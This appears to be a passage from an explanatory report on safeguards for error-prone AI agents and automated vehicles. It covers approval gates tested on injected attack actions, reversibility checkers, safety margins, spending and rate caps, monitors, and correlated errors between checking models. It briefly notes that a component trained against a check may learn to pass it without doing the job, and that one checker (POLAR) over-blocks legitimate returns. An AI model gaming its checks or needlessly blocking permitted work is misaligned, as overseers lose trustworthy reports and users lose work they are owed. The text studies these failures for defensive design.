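Once the agent has read any data, their "session guard" treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. These actions include visiting a web page, because an agent can leak private data in the address it requests.

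| Gate | Attack actions sent for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Simple read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more approval requests in the harmless runs. All 11 actions came from a simulated Slack workspace and depend on how the guard treats web visits. Requests in that workspace's harmless runs rose from 34 to 47, partly offset by four fewer in another setting. A company whose agents often read web pages can therefore expect a larger rise than the total suggests. Each gate would request approval for roughly 22 percent of the actions in harmless runs, enough to make approval fatigue a concern.

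Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the guard would have prevented these attacks. The replay shows when the gate would have prompted a person, but not how that person would have answered or what the agent would have done next. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much older than today's models, and the researchers classified the benchmarks' tools themselves. They also say that their recovery tests used selected cases and did not cover two people writing at the same moment, so the results cannot show how often recovery succeeds in production.

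### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to reverse each state-changing action before it runs. A person first records which tools can reverse which others, and under what conditions. POLAR then works backwards from the proposed action, using the current data, to find a sequence of reversing steps. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score 1, compensation scores less because it loses something, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its worst step. POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or it finds no complete sequence.

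Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse in the shop. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which are legitimate requests even though the shop can't fully reverse them. Checking such requests more carefully makes more sense than refusing them all.

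The airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, the full system raised the score by 0.080, while a version that accepted only exact inverses raised it by 0.087. The airline's tools had no exact inverses, so this version blocked nearly every change. Refusing more often might therefore work just as well as searching. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. POLAR does not run the reversing steps to check that they work, so it could approve an action based on an incomplete undo, like Git's soft reset.

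L3M works out how reversible a tool is from what its code can do. Each kind of effect, such as changing a file or contacting a website, has an "undo ceiling", the strongest claim anyone may make about reversing it. The four ceilings are read-only, reversible, reversible for the agent's own state only, and irreversible. A tool takes the weakest ceiling among its effects, so one that edits a file and then posts it online counts as irreversible. If a tool is labeled more reversible than its effects allow, L3M does not start.

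Eisenach and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that restoring a saved file brings back the contents it had before the edit, provided that Git returns what it stored. In their formal model, an undo goes ahead only if the file still contains what the agent wrote. This matches the cautious method that never erased a colleague's work in Waghmare and Sufi's file test.

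By default, however, L3M skips the review of an irreversible action if a person has already limited where the action can reach.

| Action | Can L3M undo it? | Has a person limited its reach? | Does L3M review it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change files in the agent's own folders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push code to approved servers | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch pages from approved websites | No | Yes | No |
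| Run a shell command in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |

An approved destination limits how far a mistake can spread, but it doesn't make the mistake reversible. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent could copy a secret key into a file and push it to an approved server, after which L3M could not get the key back. An error budget should count such a push as irreversible, even though L3M lets it run without review.

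## Setting safety margins and limits on scale

Approval gates and undo windows take time that some systems don't have. Nobody can reverse a collision or ask a person to approve each decision to brake. But a car can keep enough distance to stop even when it detects an obstacle late. For a software agent, the equivalent is a limit on how much it can spend, change or reach. Such margins and limits work even if nobody recognises the error, but they also slow the system down when the component is right.

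### From a perception error to a stopping distance

A car at speed v travels vτ during its reaction time τ, and then v²/(2a) while it brakes at a steady rate a. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 10 metres plus 33.3 metres, or 43.3 metres, to stop.

Perception errors can make that distance too short. The car may detect an obstacle δ seconds late and travel on at full speed in the meantime. It may also overestimate the distance by a fraction ε, so that with an error of 5 percent an obstacle 100 metres away appears to be 105 metres away. To stop in time, the car needs a measured distance of at least:

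(1 + ε)[v(τ + δ) + v²/(2a)]

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and an overestimate of 5 percent, the required distance rises to 56 metres. A car with these errors that allowed only 43.3 metres would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s (43 km/h).

If a bend limits the car's view to 43.3 metres, it has to slow down instead.

| Extra delay | Range overestimate | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with a 43.3 m view |
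|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.3 m | 20.0 m/s |
| None | 5% | 45.5 m | 19.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | None | 53.3 m | 17.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 5% | 56.0 m | 17.0 m/s |

Slowing to 17 m/s adds about nine seconds to each kilometre. The delay causes most of that lost time, so in this example the team would gain more from a faster detector than from one that measures distance more accurately. The braking rate matters even more. If a wet road halves it to 3 m/s², the car needs 91 metres at 20 m/s.

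### Choosing the size of the error to allow for

Designers base a margin on the tail of the error distribution rather than the average, because many errors are larger than the average. They might set δ to a delay that only 1 percent of approaches exceed. If they choose ε the same way, at least one of the two allowances will be too small in up to 2 percent of approaches.

The team should measure the delay over whole approaches instead of calculating it from the miss rate per frame. At ten frames a second, each missed frame adds 0.1 seconds, or two metres at 20 m/s. If a detector missed 5 percent of frames independently, it would miss all five frames in a given run about once in three million times. But missed frames tend to come together, as in the earlier example of unusual cars, so long delays can be much more common than that.

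Conformal prediction sets the bound without assuming a particular shape for the error distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the procedure. The team collects n errors on cases the model did not see in training and sorts them from smallest to largest. The bound is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of new errors that the team accepts will be larger than the bound. With 999 errors and α at 1 percent, the bound is the 990th error.

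This works because a new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked by size with the 999 old ones. It therefore has a 99 percent chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest old error.

The 99 percent figure is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 999 errors, the true coverage of a particular bound will be between about 98.4 and 99.5 percent nine times out of ten. Stricter bounds need more data. A 99 percent bound needs at least 99 errors, a 99.99 percent bound needs 9,999, and a bound that fails once in a billion cases needs about a billion. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace the other safeguards when the tolerable rate of harm is very low.

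A margin that holds on average can still fail every time for one group, as with the wheelchair users in the earlier example. If 1 percent of a car's approaches are in fog, a 99 percent margin could fail in all of them. Angelopoulos and Bates's remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which works only if the car can detect fog.

### Planning a path with these margins

Robotics researchers have recently built conformal margins into planning software. In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) simulated a vehicle that draws an ellipse around each obstacle from noisy sensor readings. For a set of obstacles with known outlines, they calculated the factor by which each ellipse had to grow to contain the real obstacle. They then enlarged every new ellipse by a high quantile of those factors, and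 a controller kept the vehicle outside the enlarged ellipses. The resulting probability guarantee applies to each obstacle separately, so if each of ten ellipses has a 99 percent chance of containing its obstacle, the chance that all ten do could be as low as 90 percent.

Margins around moving obstacles need to grow with time, because the obstacles may turn or change speed. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on a robot that balances on a ball, therefore uses a separate margin for each step of the planned path.

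Errors at successive moments of a drive are related, so a team can't treat them as independent. It could divide the permitted failure rate among the time steps, but a 95 percent guarantee over 50 steps would then require 99.9 percent at each step, which would make the margins very wide. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the track into regions and sets an error bound for each, so that all the bounds together hold for a whole run with 95 percent probability.

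This method was tested on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers round a corner using lidar and makes its largest errors near the corner. With nine regions, the bounds held in 97.5 percent of 2,000 test runs. A mathematical analysis of the car's motion showed that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls whenever the bounds hold. With only four regions, the guaranteed distance was about 16 centimetres. The best version of an existing method, which varies the bound over time instead, guaranteed 20 centimetres, so the improvement was small. The nine-region analysis took 212 hours, which is acceptable for checking a design but not for choosing a margin on the road.

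A wider outline doesn't help if the sensor never detects the obstacle. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) includes robot tests with lidar that misses glass 18.8 percent of the time. If the sensor never detects an obstacle, the delay in the stopping formula is infinite, so no distance is long enough and the car needs another sensor that can detect the obstacle.

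The ranking argument fails if new cases come from different conditions than the calibration data. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle sharing a two-lane corridor with two others. They calibrated its predictions of the others' movements in one setting, then tested it in ten settings where the others moved differently. With the margins from the first setting, a vehicle that planned its whole route at the start often failed to stay safe. Replanning at every step prevented many of these failures, even though the predictions remained poor.

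Rahaman and colleagues then made the margins depend on the other vehicles' sideways speed, which their vehicle could observe, and added an allowance for the remaining difference between the calibration data and actual conditions. These margins met the 90 percent target in all ten settings, with almost no collisions. But the allowance has to be at least as large as that difference, and they acknowledge that nobody can know how large the difference is without prior information or test data. Their experiment also covered errors in predicting movement, not in detecting obstacles.

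### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The stopping formula treats the obstacle as stationary. For traffic, the best-known formal rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the rule, which was intended as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car can't prevent every crash, because others may drive into it, but it can avoid causing one.

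For a car at speed v behind another at speed u, the minimum distance is:

vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here A is the most the rear car might accelerate during its reaction time, a is the least it will brake afterwards, and b is the most the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least a once its reaction time has passed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front if the front car doesn't brake harder than b or drive backwards.

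Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds without accelerating, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the minimum distance between them is 18.3 metres. With no assumed limit on the front car's braking, the distance rises to 43.3 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine which risks a driver may ignore.

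*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that the rule's formula compares only where the two cars stop. Intel, which was using the rule in test cars with Mobileye, supported the project. A rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The paper added a term to the formula for such cases.

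They also point out that RSS "simply assumes that distance is known", so the proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately and aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. To reach that rate, they rely on several sensing systems whose mistakes are nearly independent, an assumption the next section examines. They expect ordinary measurement errors to matter less because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps more than the minimum distance.

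*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends adding distance in case the sensors are slightly wrong, as δ and ε do in the stopping formula. But this extra distance doesn't cover sideways errors. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a vehicle stopped in its lane 150 metres ahead. A position error of five metres, about 3 percent of the distance, could make that vehicle appear to be at the roadside. The car would then fail to brake, so it needs a separate allowance for sideways errors.

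### Limits for software agents

*Planning for Mistakes* includes hard-coded ranges of acceptable values among its guardrails. For an agent, such limits can apply to money, data, speed and access.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money lost per run, day or month | Losses that don't pass through the capped account |
| Cap on records per run | How many records one run can damage | Damage to one vital record, or the same mistake in many runs |
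| Rate limit | Damage done before someone notices | A single destructive command |
| Narrow credentials | The systems and operations the agent can reach | Mistakes within that access |
| Sandbox | Effects outside an isolated copy of the system | Errors in work that someone later copies out |

The right limit depends on the error. A rate limit would not have stopped the single command that deleted PocketOS's database, but a token with narrower permissions would have.

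A cap lets designers calculate a maximum loss even when they don't know how bad an error could be. Suppose an agent buys supplies in 10,000 runs a month and can spend at most $500 per run. If five runs go wrong, they can lose at most $2,500 in total. Without a cap, the loss depends on the worst purchase the agent could make, which a short test is unlikely to reveal.

The cap for each run holds whatever the error rate is, but the monthly total depends on that rate. If a faulty update made every run go wrong, about 330 runs could lose up to $165,000 in a day. A daily spending cap of $30,000 would limit that loss, although it has to leave room for legitimate purchases. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent could spend $30,000 just before midnight and another $30,000 just after, so a cap on any 24-hour period is safer.

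A rate limit caps the damage an agent can do before someone stops it. The maximum is the agent's rate of work multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. If an agent can change ten records a minute and someone stops it after three hours, it can damage at most 1,800 records. Halving either the rate or the time halves the maximum.

These calculations hold only if the agent cannot raise its own limits or avoid them by splitting a task into several runs. The payment provider or the database should therefore enforce the limits and apply them to the combined total of all the agent's runs.

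### What caution costs

A large margin can cause harm. If a car at high speed brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the car behind may hit it. Even when the braking is justified, the responses RSS requires can be "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel efficiency, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes. A designer can reduce needless stops by making the car wait until it is more certain, but the wait adds to δ, as it did in the test car involved in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

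Koopman and colleagues calculated how much the minimum following distance depends on what the designer assumes about braking. Both cars in their example travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the rear car takes half a second to react. Braking rates are in g, where 1 g is about 9.8 m/s².

| Rear car can brake at | Front car brakes at up to 0.7 g | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on front car's braking |
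|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.6 g | 27 m | 41 m | 72 m |
| At least 0.4 g | 57 m | 70 m | 102 m |
| At least 0.05 g, as on ice | 682 m | 695 m | 727 m |

A car that always kept the distance needed on ice would leave a gap of about 700 metres on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into smaller sets of conditions, each with its own margin. The car can then use a shorter distance on dry roads, but it has to detect when conditions change. They also suggest switching to a more cautious margin before a change is confirmed, for example when the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

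One proposal is to start with a cautious vehicle, perhaps limited to 20 km/h in many situations, and allow higher speeds as engineers test each set of conditions. An AI agent's owner could likewise start with low caps and raise them one type of task at a time.

To choose a cap, the owner can compare the cost of interrupted work with the losses the cap prevents. The table continues the purchasing agent example. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a bad run spends the full amount the cap allows, or $20,000 if there is no cap, and that a person takes over each legitimate task the cap stops, at a cost of $10. The numbers of stopped tasks are also assumptions.

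| Cap per run | Legitimate tasks stopped per month | Cost of stopped tasks | Maximum loss from five bad runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $10,500 |
| $500 | 200 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| $2,000 | 30 | $300 | $10,000 | $10,300 |
| $10,000 | 2 | $20 | $50,000 | $50,020 |
| None | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Of these options, the $500 cap is the cheapest. But if users abandon the stopped tasks instead of passing them to a person, and each abandoned task costs $50, the total is $12,500 with the $500 cap and $11,500 with the $2,000 cap. A better agent also justifies a looser cap. If bad runs fall from five a month to one every two months, and stopped tasks still cost $10 each, the $2,000 cap costs $1,300 a month and the $500 cap costs $2,250.

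Where an error could kill someone, the designer should first find the safety margins that keep harm within the tolerable rate, then choose the one with the fewest other drawbacks. Otherwise, the convenience of many passengers could outweigh a death in the calculation.

Users may also switch off a limit that interrupts them too often, just as many Claude Code users skip its permission checks. In the original example, if users disable the $500 cap for 10 percent of runs, the expected total cost rises from $4,500 to about $14,000 a month, because those runs can lose $20,000 each. A $2,000 cap that everyone leaves on would cost $10,300 a month. The looser cap is cheaper if users disable the stricter one for more than about 6 percent of runs, so the owner needs to record how often users disable it.

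## Checking outputs and switching to a backup

A downstream check restricts a component only when something appears to be wrong, whereas a spending cap or a following distance always applies. The check therefore needs a fallback that can take over before the harm happens.

### Doer, checker and fallback

The train controller that brakes when the train leans too far is the checker in a doer-checker arrangement, and an approval gate is a checker that acts before a command runs. Control engineers call one complete version of the arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, so that engineers could try new control software without risking the machine. It has three parts:

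- A complex controller, which may be a learned component, runs the system most of the time.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have analysed it thoroughly and trust it to keep the system safe.
- A switch gives control to the simple controller if the next command could take the system to a state from which the simple controller can't recover.

The complex controller can then issue any command without causing an accident, provided that the switch and the simple controller work. Timing the switch is difficult. If the fallback responds and brakes like the car in the earlier stopping example, it needs 43.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the checker has to raise the alarm at least that far before the obstacle. Designers often require several alarms in a row, because otherwise a single bad reading would stop the car. If the checker runs ten times a second, the car travels another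 eight metres when the system waits for five alarms instead of one.

For a software agent, the fallback might be read-only access or a person who takes over the task. Stopping immediately isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases could leave some records in both and others in neither, so the fallback has to finish or reverse the step in progress.

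### When checking is easier than doing

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a proof checker such as Lean only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a faulty proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which one line is 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1). A checker can reject that line without knowing how to prove the theorem.

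Software tests are also easier to run than programs are to write, but they offer less assurance, because a faulty program can pass every test in a fixed set. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude this case from their theory of agent networks by assuming that a check sometimes returns no answer but never approves a wrong one. A missing answer usually requires only a retry, whereas later stages will treat a wrongly approved answer as correct. A component trained against a particular check may also learn to pass it without doing the job, a problem covered in the section on verifying safeguards.

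Physical limits can make a checker simple too. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its checker compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects, so it doesn't have to distinguish a person from a crate.

An emergency braking system is harder to check if it has to stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for moving vehicles. A simple laser signal can't tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for both would be of little use. A checker that uses camera images needs a neural network to find the pedestrians, so it has the same kind of perception problem as the component it checks. The designer can accept the needless stops or keep the car away from pedestrians. Otherwise, the designer has to use the second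 network, which is also unreliable, and measure how often both networks miss the same person.

Sharing a sensor, or the software that processes its readings, causes a similar problem. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software mishandled spikes in the data on the angle of the airflow over the wings. Airbus uses differently designed programs for flight control, but this software had no such backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) mention the case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

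### What a monitor can watch

Ferreira and colleagues classify external monitors of perception models by whether they check the model's inputs, its internal representation or its outputs. Older safety monitors instead check the system's decisions and their effects, and often rely on the perception being correct.

| What the monitor watches | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The image is too dark or blurred | A wrong answer about a clear, ordinary image |
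| Internal states | The network's neurons respond in an unfamiliar pattern | An error that produces a familiar pattern |
| Outputs | An object's position jumps ten metres between frames | A wrong answer that is plausible and steady |
| Effects | The train leans too far in a curve | Harm that happens as soon as the effect appears |

Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so they would test a monitor on how well it detects wrong predictions. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a model that inspects photographs of welds at a Renault plant. In a test on 11,000 images, simple rules detected 90 to 100 percent of those that were noticeably blurred, too dark or too bright, but 21 to 32 percent of the alarms were false. The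 test measured how well the rules detected degraded images, not wrong verdicts on welds, so it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the monitor would catch.

A single wrong output is often harmless, but the same error repeated for several seconds may cause harm. Kaakai and Raffi therefore propose monitoring the current value, the recent past (to detect oscillations, for example) and the projected trend. They had results only for the current value.

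A monitor that suspects an error can withhold the output. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues show how to calculate the effects. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 3 percent of cases, and a monitor withholds 80 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones. Wrong answers then reach the rest of the system in 0.6 percent of cases instead of 3 percent. But the system gets no answer in about 7.3 percent of cases, and the classifier was right in two-thirds of those.

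Whether rejecting uncertain outputs is an improvement depends on the fallback. Zoppi and colleagues point out that a car can safely reject an uncertain reading of a traffic sign if it recognises the sign soon enough afterwards. A train can stop when it no longer gets answers, but an aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

### Asking the same question several times

Another way to check an answer is to ask for it again. This works against errors that occur at random, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed with a system named MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

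MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. If 0.2 percent of the answers were wrong and the system accepted the first answer each time, it would make about 2,100 mistakes. Instead, it repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-k.

To see why this works, suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability q, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability:

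1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))ᵏ)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that all s steps are right. To reach an overall success rate of t, k has to be the smallest whole number that is at least:

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln(q/(1 − q))

The table gives the result for the 20-disk puzzle and a 95 percent chance of overall success.

| Error rate per answer | k needed | Average answers per step | Overall success with that k | Overall success with k one lower |
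|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% | 80% |

A model that makes fifty times as many errors needs only a little over three times as many answers. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, with k set to 3, and it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened much more often when the system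 allowed longer answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The task was unusually favourable to voting. Every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it. The researchers knew the right answer to every move, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose k. The moves were all similar, and the software could compare answers exactly. Proposing a move also changed nothing outside the model, so it could be repeated safely. An agent that makes payments would have to vote on the proposed payment and then make it only once.

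Most importantly, voting fails when the model usually gives the same wrong answer on a step. If it does so 60 percent of the time, the wrong answer wins 77 percent of the time when k is 3 and 96 percent of the time when k is 8. A few difficult steps can matter too, even if the model usually gets them right. If 100 of the million moves had an error rate of 10 percent, those moves alone would give the run a 13 percent chance of failing when k is 3.

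### How shared failures change the arithmetic

Two safeguards, or a component and its safeguard, have shared failures when they fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Suppose one check misses 17 percent of harmful actions and a second misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, 3.4 percent get past both.

Now suppose the separate miss rates are the same, but both checks always miss the same 10 percent of cases. Among the other 90 percent, the first check misses cases amounting to 7 percent of the total, and the second misses 10 percent of the total. If those remaining misses are independent, they coincide in 0.07 × 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.8 percent of all cases. Both checks therefore miss about 10.8 percent of all cases, more than three times the result of simply multiplying their separate miss rates.

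In the earlier budget, the second check on irreversible actions could miss at most 24.5 percent of what the gate let through. With the shared group, even a check with a 20 percent miss rate would exceed that limit, because it would miss 10.8 of the 17 percent that pass the gate, or 63 percent. Irreversible losses would then occur about every 19 months instead of the budgeted 48.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a general formula for this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of cases that both miss is:

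p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The result can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates. With miss rates of 17 and 20 percent, a correlation just over 0.05 is enough to exceed the 24.5 percent limit. Measured correlations between language models are much higher.

### Language models are often wrong together

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

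Using a checker from another company helps less than designers might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

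Adding more models has limited value too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n votes with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is 2.2 for this panel. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

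The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. The answers are less open to interpretation in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

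A designer can't predict these joint failures from pairs of models and has to test the whole group. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could have been right more than 94.8 percent of the time. The correlations between pairs had predicted a joint failure rate of 2.3 percent. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

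Disagreement between models can still be a useful trigger for a fallback. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. A system that acted only on unanimous answers would have been wrong on 2.9 percent of all items, compared with 28.2 percent for the best single model, but it would have sent 681 items to the fallback. That might suit a task where errors are serious and the fallback is inexpensive. About one unanimous answer in eleven was still wrong, far more than would be expected if the models made errors independently.

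People may be a better source of independent judgement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But people add little if they approve almost everything, as the testers of Claude Code did.

A team normally needs cases with known answers to measure how much the errors of two checking models overlap. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no labels. They ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so the share of pairs for which both models accept both claims is a minimum for their shared errors. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a result of zero doesn't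 show that the checks are independent.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases.

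Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults. For example, several students forgot one of the possible arrangements when deciding whether three points lay on a straight line. Others made a subtle mistake when comparing angles. Both tasks were hard in a way that led different people to the same error.

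Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that it is useless. The main obstacle used to be the cost of writing each program several times. Now that language models write code cheaply, people are trying the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the same model or similar models write every version, the versions are likely to share some mistakes.

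### Pairing a complex channel with a very simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

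If both systems were complex, multiplying their failure rates would be wrong. When the first fails, that suggests the situation is difficult, so the second is more likely to fail too. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore usually fail together more than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby instead ask a different question about the simple system: what is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail when needed? They call a system without such a fault "perfect". Whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on the situation it faces today, so a failure of the complex system on a particular demand is no evidence about it. If the complex system fails with probability p_A on a random demand, and the simple one is imperfect with probability p_B, the probability that both fail on that demand is at most:

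p_A × p_B

This is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.

In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and both systems may depend on the same mistaken requirement or the same faulty part. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these common causes, which makes the bound about C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. Suppose the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, and assessors give the simple one a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. The product is also one in 100,000, so the bound is one in 50,000. Cutting the 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the bound only to about one in 91,000, because common causes would then account for most of it.

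A second language model cannot qualify as the simple system, because nobody can credibly claim that it will never fail. A database rule that blocks the deletion of a table without a recent backup might qualify, and so might a payment provider's fixed cap. The claim that such a safeguard will never fail covers only the harm that the rule or cap is meant to prevent, and engineers have to support it with thorough analysis, ideally including a formal proof.

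The result also differs from an ordinary miss rate. Suppose an agent attempts five forbidden deletions a month, and the rule that blocks them has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. Ignoring common causes, we would expect an average of at most 0.05 deletions a month to get through. But there is a 99 percent chance that none ever will, and a 1 percent chance that as many as five will get through every month. If even one gets through, the rule is imperfect, and the owner would have to replace it instead of counting the failure against the error budget.

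## Precedents from automated driving

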